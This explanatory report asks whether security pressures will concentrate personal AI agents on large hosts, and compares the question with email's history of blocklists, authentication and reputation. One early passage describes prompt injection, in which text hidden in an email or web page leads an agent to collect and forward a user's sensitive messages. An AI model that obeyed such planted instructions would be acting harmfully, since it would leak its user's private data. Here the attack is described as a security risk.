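# Security pressures toward centralized hosting of personal AI agents

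## What a personal AI agent is and who can run it

A personal AI agent is software that uses a language model to act for one person across their accounts, their files and the web. It can answer mail, book a trip, fill in a form or negotiate a phone bill, and it can keep working after the user closes the app. Some people run an agent on a computer at home. Others use one hosted by a company, such as Meta's Muse or OpenAI's dots, which both launched in September 2026 and run in the cloud.

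Email has long offered a similar choice. Anyone may run a mail server, but few people do. A common explanation is that large providers' spam filters also blocked legitimate mail from small, unfamiliar servers, so the owners of those servers moved to a large provider. Websites now block automated visitors, some shops refuse personal agents, and text planted on a web page can turn an agent against its user. These pressures may push most agents onto a few large hosts, as spam filters are said to have done with email.

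### The parts of an agent

When someone asks an agent to reorder printer ink, a program called the harness sends the request to a language model, along with any stored details about the user's printer. The model returns text naming an action, such as opening a shop's search page. The harness checks that the user allows the action, carries it out in a browser and sends the page's text back to the model, which names the next action. At the checkout, the harness uses a stored password or card. The shop receives a series of requests from a network address and may have little else to identify who sent them.

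An agent has four parts that matter here: the model, the harness, the stored credentials and memory, and the point from which its requests leave for the internet. The harness turns a model into an agent. It manages prompts, access to tools and the sequence of steps, according to *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers. Because the agent's actions pass through the harness, it is also a natural place to log, check and stop them. The agent's operator is whoever runs the harness and is responsible for its traffic.

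A different party can run each part. The maker of a model need not be the one who runs it, and NVIDIA counts the infrastructure that runs models as a separate layer of the agent stack. For example, Meta makes Muse Glimmer, which Intel describes as a 30-billion-parameter model for always-on local agents. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run it without Meta's servers. Another party can also hold the credentials. Muse can pay through Link, a wallet from the payments company Stripe that issues a one-time card for the purchase, and Meta (2026) plans to support the password manager 1Password.

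An agent's exit point, the computer from which it connects to websites, need not be the user's own machine. ChatGPT Work, an OpenAI product for long tasks, can sign in to websites from a virtual computer in the cloud. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* describes this computer as isolated from the user's local browser. A user in Leeds may therefore reach a website from a data centre elsewhere. Browserbase supplies browsers to other companies' agents. It has partnered with Cloudflare, whose network screens traffic for many websites, so that Browserbase can vouch for those agents cryptographically.

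The loop between harness and model is vulnerable because the model receives what the agent reads as text, just as it receives the user's instructions. In a prompt injection, an attacker places text in a web page, email or file so that the model treats it as an instruction. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a stranger's email containing hidden instructions to collect sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them to the attacker. Meta lists the possible harms as leaked private data, actions the agent is forced to take on the user's behalf, and disruption of systems.

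### Four arrangements

An agent is self-hosted if its harness runs on a machine the user controls, even if the model runs elsewhere. It is hosted if a company runs the harness on its servers and offers it as a service. People choose among four arrangements. OpenClaw, a free and open-source harness first published in November 2025, fits the first three.

| Arrangement | Model runs on | Harness runs on | Requests usually leave from | Example |
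|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own device, local model | User's device | User's device | Home or office connection | OpenClaw with Qwen 3.7 |
| Own device, rented model | Model vendor's servers | User's device | Home or office connection | OpenClaw with an OpenAI or Anthropic model |
| Rented server or managed hosting | Usually a vendor's servers | Hosting company's machine | Hosting company's network | OpenClaw on a virtual private server |
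| A company's own hosted agent | Servers the company chooses | Company's cloud | Company's cloud | Muse, dots |

Running everything at home gives the user the most control but requires the most hardware. The harness needs little memory or storage. TechRadar's *How to self-host your own AI agent* calls for a Linux machine with 4 GB of memory and 20 GB of free storage. The model needs much more memory. Perplexity, an AI search company, recommends at least 36 GB for Local Computer, its product that starts tasks with a model on the user's Mac. Even then, MacStories reports, the product can use cloud models, with the user's permission, for jobs such as browsing the web.

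That is one reason to rent the model. TechRadar treats a local model as optional and tells most readers to paste in an API key, which lets the harness call a vendor's model and charge the use to an account. The vendor then receives the prompts, including any mail or files the harness puts in them. An online shop the agent visits still receives its requests from the user's own connection.

Renting a server blurs the line between self-hosted and hosted. Someone who installs OpenClaw on a virtual private server, a slice of a machine in a data centre, still controls the harness and is its operator, but now shares a network with the hosting company's other customers. *Cloudflareの中に住む個人AI「Talorys」は、何を変えるのか* (technews, 2026) describes Talorys, an open-source agent that the user installs in a personal Cloudflare account. Its developer runs no servers. Cloudflare's machines run the harness, store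 the conversations and memory, and serve the model. The user is still the operator, but controls little of the agent except the account. With managed hosting, a company runs the harness for its customers, so their agent is hosted even if they could have installed the same open-source code themselves.

Meta chooses every component of Muse, and OpenAI does the same for dots. Meta gives each Muse user a dedicated virtual machine that holds the agent, the user's data and the credentials for connected services. A second agent on the same machine, the Sentinel, must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. Meta also plans a version encrypted with a key that only the user holds. OpenAI similarly gives each dot a cloud computer and uses its GPT-6 Astra model, though a dot can also work directly on its owner's laptop with permission (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*).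 Muse is free for most uses and launched first in the United States. OpenAI offered dots first to paying customers, but individual Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK had to wait (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*).

Cloudflare uses "personal AI agent" more narrowly. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company reserves the term for automations that control a cloud computer or browser, and treats agents on the user's own device separately. The narrower usage suits Cloudflare's concern with intermediaries between a website and its user, but it excludes on-device agents, which are the ones whose future is in doubt.

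### The hypothesis in five steps

The argument from email depends on sender reputation, which is a receiver's estimate, based on past behaviour, of how likely a sender's traffic is to be abusive. The receiver is the mail server, website, shop or service that decides whether to accept a message or request. It is more likely to accept doubtful traffic from a sender with a long clean record, which a new sender lacks even if it is honest.

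Applied to agents, the argument runs as follows.

1. Open access invites abuse.
2. Receivers cannot judge each message or request by itself, so they judge the operator behind it.
3. A good reputation is cheaper to earn at high volume.
4. Small operators move to large hosts.
5. Receivers tune their filters to the traffic of those hosts.

The tuning makes a good reputation even harder to build for the small operators who remain, so the process reinforces itself. But it depends on every step, and each step could fail separately.

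A rise in fraud, scraping or spam as agents become easier to run would be evidence that open access invites abuse. A high volume of automated traffic is not enough. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* puts non-human traffic at more than half of all internet traffic, but it also attributes 52% of crawler requests to collecting AI training data, which has little to do with personal agents. If most abuse came through accounts at the large hosts, the case for distrusting small operators would be weak.

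Lee, writing for Cloudflare in *The age of agents*, explains that the company used to sort bots into helpful and malicious ones, but agents blur that line because individual users now direct them, as well as the bots' owners. An honest shopper and a thief with a stolen card can send near-identical requests through the same agent. A receiver that can't tell them apart would fall back on the operator's record, which is a poor guide because it averages over everyone the operator serves. Rijo reports an alternative, a hashed user ID that lets a site act against a single account behind a shared agent. Wide use of such IDs would weaken, at least in part, the claim that receivers must judge the operator, though they would still have to trust the operator that issues the IDs.

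Reputation systems favour large operators when they impose a cost or threshold that does not shrink with the operator. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, a critique of the draft standard by which automated software signs its web requests, says that Cloudflare's lists of recognised bots and agents impose such a threshold. Applicants must reach a certain volume of traffic, and Cloudflare delists those whose traffic goes quiet. One person's agent could hardly qualify, however much its owner paid. Signing requests, by contrast, costs a small operator almost nothing. If receivers came to accept a valid signature and a short clean record, regardless of traffic volume, large operators would lose much of their advantage.

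Whether blocking by websites pushes people to large hosts is the hardest part of the argument to test, because people have other reasons to move. TechRadar's self-hosting guide covers the command line, a configuration file and a container system, while Meta promises that Muse needs no technical experience. Muse could win nearly the whole market even if no website ever blocked a self-hosted agent, so its growth alone wouldn't be evidence that blocking drove people to it. Better evidence would come from self-hosters who gave up after websites turned their agents away, or from a trial in which the same agent succeeded more often from a large host's network than from a home connection. The agent might well do better from home, because it would share an IP address with its owner's ordinary browsing, and a shop may have trouble telling the two apart.

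A sign of filter tuning would be that small operators are refused more often as the large hosts grow, even though the small operators' behaviour has not changed. But a large host's traffic is easy to recognise, so sites can easily refuse it as well as admit it. Cloudflare's *See the agents, set the terms* (2026) announced controls that let site owners manage how personal agents access their sites, and Rijo reports that customers can block some agents only on pages that carry advertising. If many sites used such controls to keep the large hosts out, an agent that runs at home and draws no attention would benefit.

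### What could concentrate, and how to measure it

The model, the harness and the exit point can each become concentrated in a few companies without the others. For example, a million people could run OpenClaw on their own machines but rent their models from the same two vendors, or a thousand small companies could write their own harnesses but send all their traffic through Browserbase. The two kinds of security pressure also affect different parts. Defences against unknown senders act on the exit point, because that is what a receiver can check. Prompt injection is a problem of the model and the harness, and it favours whoever can best train the model and constrain the harness. A relay, which sends traffic for small operators and lends them its reputation, would concentrate the exit point but leave every harness where it is. Nearly all of the five steps could then hold without anyone having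 to give up a self-hosted agent.

The simplest measure of concentration is the combined share of the two largest operators. If they serve 40% and 25% of users, the figure is 65%. This measure doesn't show how evenly the two split their combined share. Shares of 60% and 5% give the same total as shares of 33% and 32%, although a single company dominates only in the first case.

The figure also depends heavily on what one counts. Suppose that, of 1,000 users, 400 use host A's agent, 250 use host B's and 350 each run their own. The two largest operators then serve 65% of users. If A and B run their agents on their own models, and 300 of the self-hosters rent a model from one or the other, the same two companies supply the models for 95% of users. If each self-hosted agent sends four times as many requests as a hosted one, the two hosts account for only 32% of the traffic that websites receive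 from these agents.

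## How email receivers came to judge the sender

SMTP, the protocol that carries mail between servers, dates from 1982, and its designers did not prioritize security. *Not that Simple* (Holzbauer, Ullrich and colleagues, 2022) reports that until the late 1990s many mail servers passed on messages from anyone by default. Receivers had no way to check the sender's name on a message. They could see the network address that had connected to them, which is much harder to fake, so they began by judging the address.

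Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026) trace this history in *Agentic AI*. As unsolicited bulk mail grew in the 1990s, administrators wrote keyword filters. Volunteer groups such as Spamhaus and SpamCop then published lists of abusive addresses that any mail server could consult. The groups' criteria were fairly open, and the owner of a listed address could argue for its removal. But some lists covered whole address ranges, which penalised people who merely used the same provider as a spammer. From the mid-2000s, spammers sent mail through botnets, networks of infected home computers, which gave them a constant supply of new addresses. Large providers responded with classifiers, programs that learn to recognise spam by analysing many customers' mail. The more mail a provider handled, the better its classifiers became, and the providers kept the data to themselves. Much of the coordination among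 receivers moved to M3AAWG, an industry group that restricts its membership and does not publish its proceedings.

Receivers kept the older defences when they added newer ones, so a new mail server now faces all of them.

### One message, check by check

Suppose someone rents a small virtual server, installs a mail program, registers a domain and emails a friend at a Gmail address. Providers differ in the order and detail of their checks, but the message faces roughly the following ones.

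Mail from a self-hosted server may not get out at all. Mail servers connect to one another through port 25, which many access providers and cloud companies block to stop infected laptops and throwaway accounts from sending spam. In Hacker News' *Ask HN* discussion of self-hosted mail, a customer of the cloud company Vultr reported that it opens the port on request once an account has been in good standing for at least a month. Home connections often have dynamic addresses, which access providers reassign among their customers, and Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* warn that Outlook.com may refuse connections from such addresses.

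Receivers have reason to distrust home IP addresses. *Shining Light into the Tunnel* (2024) examined spam sent through residential proxies, which pass strangers' traffic through devices in people's homes. The receiving servers broke off 76% of these connections before the sender had named a recipient or sent any of the message. About 6% of the connections ended in a delivered email. People who run legitimate mail servers at home connect from the same kind of address.

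If the connection opens, the receiver may look up the sending address on a blocklist. As Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain in *HADES Attack*, the lookup uses the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of names and addresses. To check 192.0.2.10, for example, the receiver reverses the numbers to get 10.2.0.192, adds the blocklist's domain name and looks up the result. If DNS returns a code such as 127.0.0.2, the blocklist lists the address as a source of spam, and the receiver rejects the message. If DNS has no such name, the address is not on the list. Li and colleagues searched 190 million bounce reports that Coremail, a large Chinese mail company, received over 15 months. They found 307,244 domains that used blocklists, and about 90% of those domains relied on Spamhaus.

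A rented address comes with its previous tenant's record, and sometimes with its neighbours' records too. The blocklist Uceprotect, for example, lists address blocks and entire networks as well as single addresses. A new operator can check an address's history before using it but cannot change that history. Even among popular domains, up to 77% of the outgoing servers that Li and colleagues tracked had been on a blocklist at some time. But a company with dozens of outgoing servers can keep sending through the others while it sorts out one listing, whereas someone with a single server has to wait.

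Some receivers then use greylisting, deliberately rejecting a sender's first attempt with a temporary error and waiting for a retry. A proper mail server tries again after a few minutes, but much spam software does not. Holzbauer and colleagues found that greylisting cut spam by about half without affecting regular delivery. It briefly delays mail from an honest small operator.

The receiver also checks that the sending server's IP address and name match. A DNS record turns the name into an address, and a reverse record turns the address back into a name. Google's *Email sender guidelines* require the two records to agree. Without a reverse record, a server can look like a machine on a dynamic address, according to Yahoo's *FAQs*. The hosting company usually controls the reverse record, so the operator may need its help once to set it up.

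Next come SPF, DKIM and DMARC, which together tie a message to a domain:

- **SPF** is a list, published by the domain's owner, of the addresses that may send mail for it.
- **DKIM** is a cryptographic signature. The sending server signs each message with a private key, and the receiver checks it against a public key in the domain's DNS. A valid signature identifies the domain that signed and shows that nobody has altered the message since.
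- **DMARC** connects these checks to the From address that the reader sees. SPF or DKIM must pass for that same domain. The owner also publishes a policy telling receivers whether to do nothing about mail that fails, quarantine it or reject it.

A fraudster can pass SPF for their own domain while showing a bank's address in the From line. DMARC lets the receiver detect the mismatch.

All of this takes setup time and some skill, but it doesn't require any sending volume or history. The main risk for a beginner is a careless SPF record. A customer who authorises a web host's whole address range also authorises the host's other customers, and *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) showed that such broad records make mail easier to forge.

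Authentication identifies the sender but does not show that the sender is honest, because a spammer can register a domain and set up all three records. *Shining Light into the Tunnel* attributes only 0.3% of failed deliveries to failed authentication, compared with 30% to blocklists and 69% to content filters. Authentication is useful because it lets the receiver keep a record of each sender under a stable name. *Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service* (2006) describes an early system in which a webmail provider authenticated the sending domain, then used a simple formula to classify it as spammy or not.

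A new server is at a disadvantage on reputation, which takes time and traffic to build. Yahoo weighs the reputations of the IP address, its whole network, the domain and the links in the message. Google tracks volume and feedback for each domain and IP address, and limits how much mail either can deliver in a given time. Senders who share an IP address share its reputation and quota, so one heavy sender can use up the quota for all of them. Google advises anyone who plans to send a lot of mail to start by sending a little to people who want it, and to increase the volume slowly.

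A content filter then examines the text, links and formatting. Google is less likely to mark a message as spam if the sender is in the recipient's contacts. This helps a personal sender regardless of volume, because a friend who has saved the new address may get the message even though the server has no sending history.

The recipient makes the last judgement and can report the message as spam, which lowers the domain's reputation for later messages. Complaint rates are harsh on low-volume senders. One complaint gives a newsletter that sends 5,000 messages a rate of 0.02%, but gives someone who sends five messages in a day a rate of 20%.

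### The bulk-sender rules

In February 2024 Google and Yahoo began requiring authentication from bulk senders, and Microsoft followed in May 2025. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* and Microsoft's *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com* both set the threshold for bulk sending at about 5,000 messages. Yahoo refuses to publish a threshold. The email vendor Egressif describes Yahoo's rules as much like Google's, and another vendor, Palisade, gives Yahoo's complaint limit for bulk senders as 0.3%.

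| | Google | Yahoo | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who counts as a bulk sender | About 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts | "Significant volume", with no figure | More than 5,000 messages a day to its consumer mailboxes |
| Authentication | SPF, DKIM and DMARC | Much like Google's | SPF, DKIM and DMARC |
| Complaint limit | Stay below 0.1% and never reach 0.3% | Below 0.3% | None in these rules |
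| Penalty | Spam folder, or temporary or permanent rejection | Spam folder, delay or rejection | Rejection |
| Not covered | Mail to Google Workspace accounts | Yahoo Japan | Mail to business mailboxes |

Google counts mail from a domain and its subdomains together, so a company cannot stay under the bulk-sender threshold by splitting its newsletters between two subdomains. A domain that reaches the threshold once remains a bulk sender permanently. Google has enforced its rules more strictly since November 2025, but not every breach leads to rejection. Mail that lacks valid authentication, a reverse DNS record or an encrypted connection may be rejected or sent to spam. A sender that draws too many complaints, or sends marketing mail without a one-click unsubscribe link, loses access to Google's help with delivery problems. If its complaint rate exceeded 0.3%, it regains access after seven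 consecutive days below that limit.

Microsoft's penalty is less clear because its own pages conflict. BetaNews' *Microsoft cracks down on bulk email with strict new Outlook rules* (2025) reported outright rejection from 5 May 2025, and Microsoft's support page on the error also describes rejection. Microsoft's guidelines for senders still describe sending mail to the junk folder first and rejecting it later. Microsoft explained in replies under its *Strengthening Email Ecosystem* (2025) that it had left out business mailboxes because companies' complicated mail routes can break DMARC.

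Someone who sends five personal messages a day is far below both published thresholds. Google's rules for all senders still require SPF or DKIM, a reverse DNS record, an encrypted connection, standard formatting and a complaint rate below 0.3%. A careful beginner can meet all of these except the complaint limit before sending any mail. The bulk rules therefore mainly affect large senders and cannot by themselves explain why small operators would leave.

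As its FAQ is worded, however, Google helps with delivery problems only for bulk senders that meet every requirement. A small sender whose mail lands in spam is exempt from the bulk rules but has no claim to that help. Yahoo is more open to newcomers. A new sender, or one with a new address, can fill in a form, and Yahoo may adjust its record of that sender after a review, though it does not guarantee that mail will reach the inbox.

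### A reputation calculation

A reputation system that looks fair can shut out a sender who has done nothing wrong, as a worked example shows. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from any provider's formula.

Suppose a receiver expects 40% of the mail from an unknown address to be spam, and gives that expectation the weight of 200 past messages. In effect, every new sender starts with 80 spam messages on its record out of 200. After the receiver has seen *n* real messages, of which *s* were spam, its estimate is

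(80 + *s*) / (200 + *n*).

The receiver accepts senders whose estimate is below 5%. If a sender never sends spam, *s* is zero, and the estimate, 80 / (200 + *n*), falls below 0.05 once *n* exceeds 1,400. A company that sends 50,000 messages a day reaches that number in about 40 minutes, while a person who sends five a day needs 280 days.

Now suppose the receiver counts only the last 30 days, which would be sensible if addresses often change hands. The person sending five messages a day never has more than 150 on record, so the estimate stays at 80/350, or about 23%, however many years the person behaves well. A clean sender needs to send at least 47 messages a day to qualify.

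Under the same formula, a large sender can qualify quickly even if some of its mail is spam. If 2% of the company's 50,000 daily messages are spam, it qualifies after about 2,330 messages, or 67 minutes. It can then deliver 1,000 spam messages a day, while the receiver still refuses mail from the person who has sent no spam.

These results depend heavily on the starting assumptions. If the initial suspicion had the weight of 20 messages instead of 200, a clean sender would need just over 140 messages, and the person sending five a day would qualify on the 29th day, even with the 30-day limit. If the receiver kept the weight of 200 but started from a 10% spam rate, perhaps because the address belonged to a well-run network, the person's estimated spam rate would fall to 5.7%, slightly too high to qualify. A receiver can therefore admit more small senders by giving its initial suspicion less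 weight or keeping records of good behaviour for longer. Either change would also help spammers, who can rent fresh addresses or build up a good record before they abuse it.

A comment in *Distribution quotes of the week* (2022), on the Linux news site LWN, describes a low-volume sender's plan to send automated messages to a few Gmail addresses from time to time, just to keep up a reputation.

### People who run their own servers

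*After self-hosting my email for twenty-three years* (Fenollosa, 2022) is the best-known account of giving up a personal mail server. It describes how the programmer Carlos Fenollosa began running a server at home in 1999, found that most other servers refused mail from residential addresses, and moved to a rented server. He set up SPF, DKIM, DMARC, reverse DNS and encryption, joined Google's and Microsoft's programmes for senders, and scored ten out of ten on a public testing service. He had used his latest address for ten years, only for personal mail, and had sent no spam from it. His messages still failed to arrive, and in September 2022 he moved his domain's mail to a large provider.

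Fenollosa's story is a clear case of someone moving to a large host because receivers refused his mail, even though he had the skill to keep hosting it himself and badly wanted to. It is weaker evidence for the volume problem in the worked example. He blamed public and private blocklists, which often cover whole address ranges, so the behaviour of other senders in his range may have hurt him more than his own low volume. Keeping sender histories for longer would help a low-volume sender, but not someone whose whole address range is on a blocklist.

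Fenollosa's proposals deal mostly with blocklists. He wanted bans to start at ten minutes and lengthen with each offence, to a day, a week and then a month, so that an IP address could recover after a spammer had left it. He also wanted receivers to stop banning whole ranges of IP addresses, send a daily notice to operators whose mail they had discarded, and give legitimate servers a way to appeal. He was willing to pay a fee for appeals. He accused the large providers of deliberately hurting small servers' delivery, but partly withdrew the accusation in a footnote.

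Others had a much easier time. In Hacker News comments on Fenollosa's post, one person who had self-hosted for 12 years said that Outlook had blocked their mail occasionally and Yahoo once, but that a few emails usually cleared the block within a day. VADOSWARE's *Self-Hosted email is the hardest it's ever been, but also the easiest* responded to Fenollosa by urging people to keep trying, arguing that the software had never been easier to run.

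The argument resumed when *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* (Berezin, 2026) reported a decline in self-hosting among popular domains. On Hacker News, one reader said they had hosted their own mail for about 35 years and saw no reason to stop. Another, with 15 years' experience, reported delivery trouble at most once every three or four years. Spamhaus had blocklisted that reader's server on the morning of the comment, but they expected the usual removal process to fix it.

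A third reader had just moved to a new hosting company after 25 years and expected trouble from its addresses, but had none. The reader had kept the same domains, so their good record may have made up for the unfamiliar address, though the reader said it might also have been luck.

Differences in setup do not explain whose mail gets through. Another participant in the same discussion had working SPF, DKIM and DMARC, was on no public blocklist and had never sent bulk mail, but still had constant trouble with Outlook and Gmail. Sean Kamath, who runs two mail servers for family, commented on Berezin's article that Google usually files the mail as spam and Hotmail claims the server is on a blocklist. Berezin replied that this is almost always Microsoft's internal list. Microsoft's removal form works for some small senders, while others get no answer or a stock reply.

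Moving to a hosting company does not always keep mail out of spam folders. One person on Hacker News reported that Gmail sent their mail to spam from both Zoho and Proton, two established mail companies. If this is common, the delivery advantage may belong to the largest providers rather than to hosted mail in general.

Some delivery failures have nothing to do with reputation. Microsoft has acknowledged a fault that could cause its servers to reject certain addresses more often for a time. The operator of a single server would struggle to tell such a fault from a bad reputation, especially if the receiver accepts a message and then hides it. Hager and Petrlic found that Microsoft's business mail service also mishandles long DNS responses, which makes authentication fail, mainly for large enterprises with many records.

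### What the delivery studies measured

Li and colleagues ran the closest thing to a controlled test. They set up a mail server and confirmed that 15 popular providers accepted its messages, then got its address onto Spamhaus's list and sent more. Seven of the 15 rejected more than 99% of the new messages. Since all 15 had accepted mail from the server before, the listing is the likely cause. A small operator whose only address is listed therefore loses the ability to deliver mail to many providers at once.

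The same project found that innocent servers can end up on these lists. The researchers got their own servers listed by 14 of the 29 blocklist providers they studied, in one case within three minutes, and showed that an outsider could do the same to someone else's server. The listings expired automatically after seven to 30 days. The study does not show how many honest small servers are listed at any given time, so we cannot tell from it how much blocklists contribute to people giving up.

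Holzbauer and colleagues studied email providers beyond the largest ones. They recruited participants through network operators' mailing lists, social media and a self-hosting forum, and asked each to send one email to eleven addresses. Each address tested a different feature, such as whether the sending server could use IPv6, the newer internet addressing system, or would retry after a temporary rejection (greylisting). The researchers could tell which features a sender's system lacked from which addresses its message failed to reach. For example, they found that 44.3% of providers could deliver over IPv6. The study is good evidence of what sending systems can do, but it does not measure how large providers treat small senders, because the researchers ran the receiving servers themselves and did not study spam-folder decisions.

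The personal accounts fill part of that gap. Fenollosa's case and others like it show that correct setup and good behaviour do not guarantee delivery. Other people have run small servers for decades, so large providers do not shut out every small sender. We cannot tell from these accounts how common either experience is, because people in trouble have more reason to post, while a thread about self-hosting attracts those who have managed to keep going. Many senders also cannot see which of their messages went to spam, so even a contented self-hoster may be losing some.

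The accounts also cannot separate the possible causes, because a bad neighbour, a young domain and a low volume of mail can all leave the sender with no reply. To separate them, researchers would have to send the same harmless messages to a panel of inboxes from new small servers and from a large host, varying the address range, domain age and daily volume one at a time. If the small servers did worse even with clean addresses and established domains, volume would be the likely reason. If they did just as well, the pressure to move would come mainly from blocklists and bad luck with addresses, which receivers could reduce without giving up reputation altogether.

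## How far email has concentrated, and how much of it spam explains

When Carlos Fenollosa moved his domain's mail to a large provider, the change was visible in public DNS records. A domain that receives mail normally publishes an MX record, a DNS entry that names the server where other servers should deliver its mail. Researchers look up these records for thousands or millions of domains, match the server names to companies, and count how many domains use each one. Repeating the count shows them how many domains have left their own servers and which companies now receive their mail, but not why the owners moved.

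### Reading a mail host from an MX record

Netflix's mail record names a server under google.com, so Google receives Netflix's mail. Other records are misleading. *Who's Got Your Mail?* (Liu, Akiwate and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of gsipartners.com, whose mail goes to Google even though its record names mailhost.gsipartners.com. That name leads to an address on Google's network, and the server there presents Google's security certificate. It is also possible to credit Google with mail that another company handles. The record for beats24-7.com leads to an address that Google owns but a mail-filtering company rents.

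To reduce such errors, Liu and colleagues relied first on the server's certificate, then on the name the server sends when another server connects, and on the MX record only when those were missing or unclear. They tested the method on 1,200 domains whose hosts they had labelled by hand, and it missed 21. The MX record alone did much worse on small sites, giving the right host for only 40% of a sample of 200 .com domains that each had a different MX record. This is probably because many web hosts give each customer a record such as mx.foo.com by default, so a customer on shared hosting appears to run its own mail server.

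In at least 11 of the 21 misses, someone was running a mail server on a rented virtual machine, and the method attributed the server to the hosting company. So even the better method tends to miss small operators like Fenollosa.

Security gateways cause a different problem. They remove spam and phishing before passing mail to a domain's real mail server, but the MX record names only the gateway. *Microsoft 365 Mail Adoption in Switzerland* (2026) sampled about 24,000 mostly Swiss domains and found that 9.7% of those with MX records pointed to Microsoft. Adding a check of the service that gives mail programs their settings raised Microsoft's share to 17.5%, including companies that keep some mailboxes on their own servers. Some customers also run a gateway under their own domain name, and Berezin warns that these white-label set-ups look exactly like self-hosting.

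An MX count also counts every domain equally, however many mailboxes it has. A bank with 50,000 employees counts the same as a florist with one unused address, and gmail.com, with all its personal accounts, is a single domain. *Veiled in Clouds?*, by Henze, Sanford and Hohlfeld, measured both domains and messages. In November 2016, 52% of 154 million .com, .net and .org domains used a cloud mail service. GoDaddy, which sells domain names and web hosting, accounted for 34.8 million of the domains, and nobody knew how many of those ever received a message. In a sample of 31 million emails from public archives and 20 volunteers' inboxes, only 13% to 25% of the mail received in 2016 had passed through a cloud service.

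### What the counts found

Berezin counts the primary mail hosts of the roughly 659,000 domains with MX records among the million most popular. The share running their own mail server fell from 44.6% in 2016 to 22.4% on 18 July 2026. By then Google received mail for 21.8% of the domains and Microsoft for 16.8%, or 38.6% together. The next named company, the security firm Proofpoint, had 1.9%.

The decline in self-hosting is less certain than it looks. The data come from the Alexa list of popular sites before 2022 and from Tranco after that. Tranco ranks a somewhat different mix of domains, so the change of list may account for part of the fall. The category is probably also too broad. *The State of Email Infrastructure* (2026), an earlier report from the same project, classified 24.1% of domains under "generic" server names such as mail.example.com in January 2026. The report notes that such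 names are the default on shared hosting from companies like GoDaddy and Hostinger. Berezin's article does not define self-hosting, but its figure of 22.4% six months later is close enough to suggest that it counts much the same group. If so, many supposed self-hosters already relied on a web host, and part of the decline is domains moving from one company to another.

Liu and colleagues applied their stricter method to 93,538 domains that stayed on the Alexa list from 2017 to 2021. Self-hosting fell from 11.7% to 7.9%. Berezin also found a decline, but at much higher levels of self-hosting. Google and Microsoft's share rose from 34.1% to 39.3%. In a random sample of 580,537 .com domains, only about 0.3% hosted their own mail in 2021.

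Ruohonen (2020), in *Measuring Basic Load-Balancing and Fail-Over Setups for Email Delivery*, found that about 24% of roughly 2.1 million domains with MX records had at least one record pointing to Google or Microsoft in November 2019. Berezin compared this with the 38.6% of 2026 and inferred growth of roughly two percentage points a year. That estimate is probably too high, because Ruohonen's list was three times as long and so included less popular sites, and Liu and colleagues had already found 34.1% in 2017 on their shorter list. The share in Liu and colleagues' own series grew by 1.3 points a year. Berezin's project recorded a similar rate, with 37.9% in January 2026 and 38.6% in July.

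Local companies often lead email hosting in Europe. Seijsener's *From Diversity to Dominance* examined nearly complete lists of the domains under five country codes. In January 2025 the five largest mail hosts held 70.1% of domains in Estonia, 66.0% in France, 61.0% in Sweden, 42.3% in Switzerland and 29.1% in Slovakia. A local or neighbouring company came first in every country, and Google and Microsoft together had only 5% to 18% of domains. Two Estonian hosts, Zone and Elkdata, received mail for about 55% of Estonian domains, up from about 49% in 2020. Email can evidently become very concentrated without Google or Microsoft in the lead. But in the three countries with data back to 2020, the number of domains at Microsoft nearly doubled in five years, and the number at Google grew by about a quarter.

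The two companies have a modest share in the widest count, *State of Email DNS 2026* (Rob, 2026), which covered 30.3 million domains in May 2026, popular or not. Google handled email for 12.0% of them and Microsoft for 9.6%. The total rises to about 26% if it includes the 4.5% at GoDaddy, which resells Microsoft's mail service under its own server names.

| Count | Date | Domains with MX records | Google and Microsoft | Self-hosted |
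|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruohonen | November 2019 | About 2.1 million, from popularity lists | About 24% | Not counted |
| Liu and colleagues | June 2021 | 93,538 that stayed popular for four years | 39.3% | 7.9% |
| Seijsener | January 2025 | Nearly all in five European countries | 5% to 18% | Not counted |
| Rob | May 2026 | 30.3 million of all kinds | 21.6% | Not counted |
| Berezin | July 2026 | About 659,000 of the top million | 38.6% | 22.4% |

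### Why the totals differ

Most of the gap between 21.6% and 38.6% comes from the choice of domains. W3Techs, which surveys the technology behind websites, finds that Google's share rises with a site's popularity. Its *Usage of Gmail as email server provider broken down by ranking* (2026) gives Google 17.3% of all sites, 24.0% of the top million and 34.2% of the top thousand. Popular sites tend to belong to organisations whose staff need mailboxes, calendars and shared documents. Rob suggests that the less popular ones are mostly small businesses whose email came with their web hosting. Many others are parked, meaning registered but unused. One parking company's mail server accounts for 1.2% of Rob's domains.

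The trend also depends on which domains are counted. W3Techs' *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of email server providers* (2025) shows the combined share of Google and Microsoft across all the sites it surveys rising from 24.4% in January 2020 to 31.8% in January 2022, then slipping to 30.0% by September 2025, while Hostinger, a cheap web host, grew from 1.3% to 3.3%. Berezin's figures suggest that the two companies kept gaining among popular domains in 2026. But a general push towards the largest hosts should also have raised their share in the wider W3Techs count, and that share has not risen since 2022.

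### Receiving mail and sending it

A more basic limitation of MX records as evidence about spam filters is that they show who receives a domain's mail, while sender reputation affects whoever sends it. Someone whose messages keep landing in spam folders can keep their mailboxes at home and send outgoing messages through a relay.

SPF records, which list a domain's permitted senders, give a rough view of how concentrated email sending is. DMARCguard (2026), a vendor that scanned 5.5 million domains, found Microsoft in 19.6% of SPF records and Google in 13.6%. *The State of Email Infrastructure* also found specialist sending services in many records, most often Amazon SES (5.9% of domains), SendGrid (4.7%) and Mailgun (4.1%). A listing does not show how much mail a service sends or whether the customer still uses it.

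Berezin's project collects records for both receiving and sending mail, so it could count the domains that receive their own mail but send through someone else. If poor deliverability were the main reason for giving up a mail server, many of the remaining self-hosters should have adopted this arrangement, and more should have done so as filters became stricter. The published totals count receiving and sending separately, so they don't show whether this happened.

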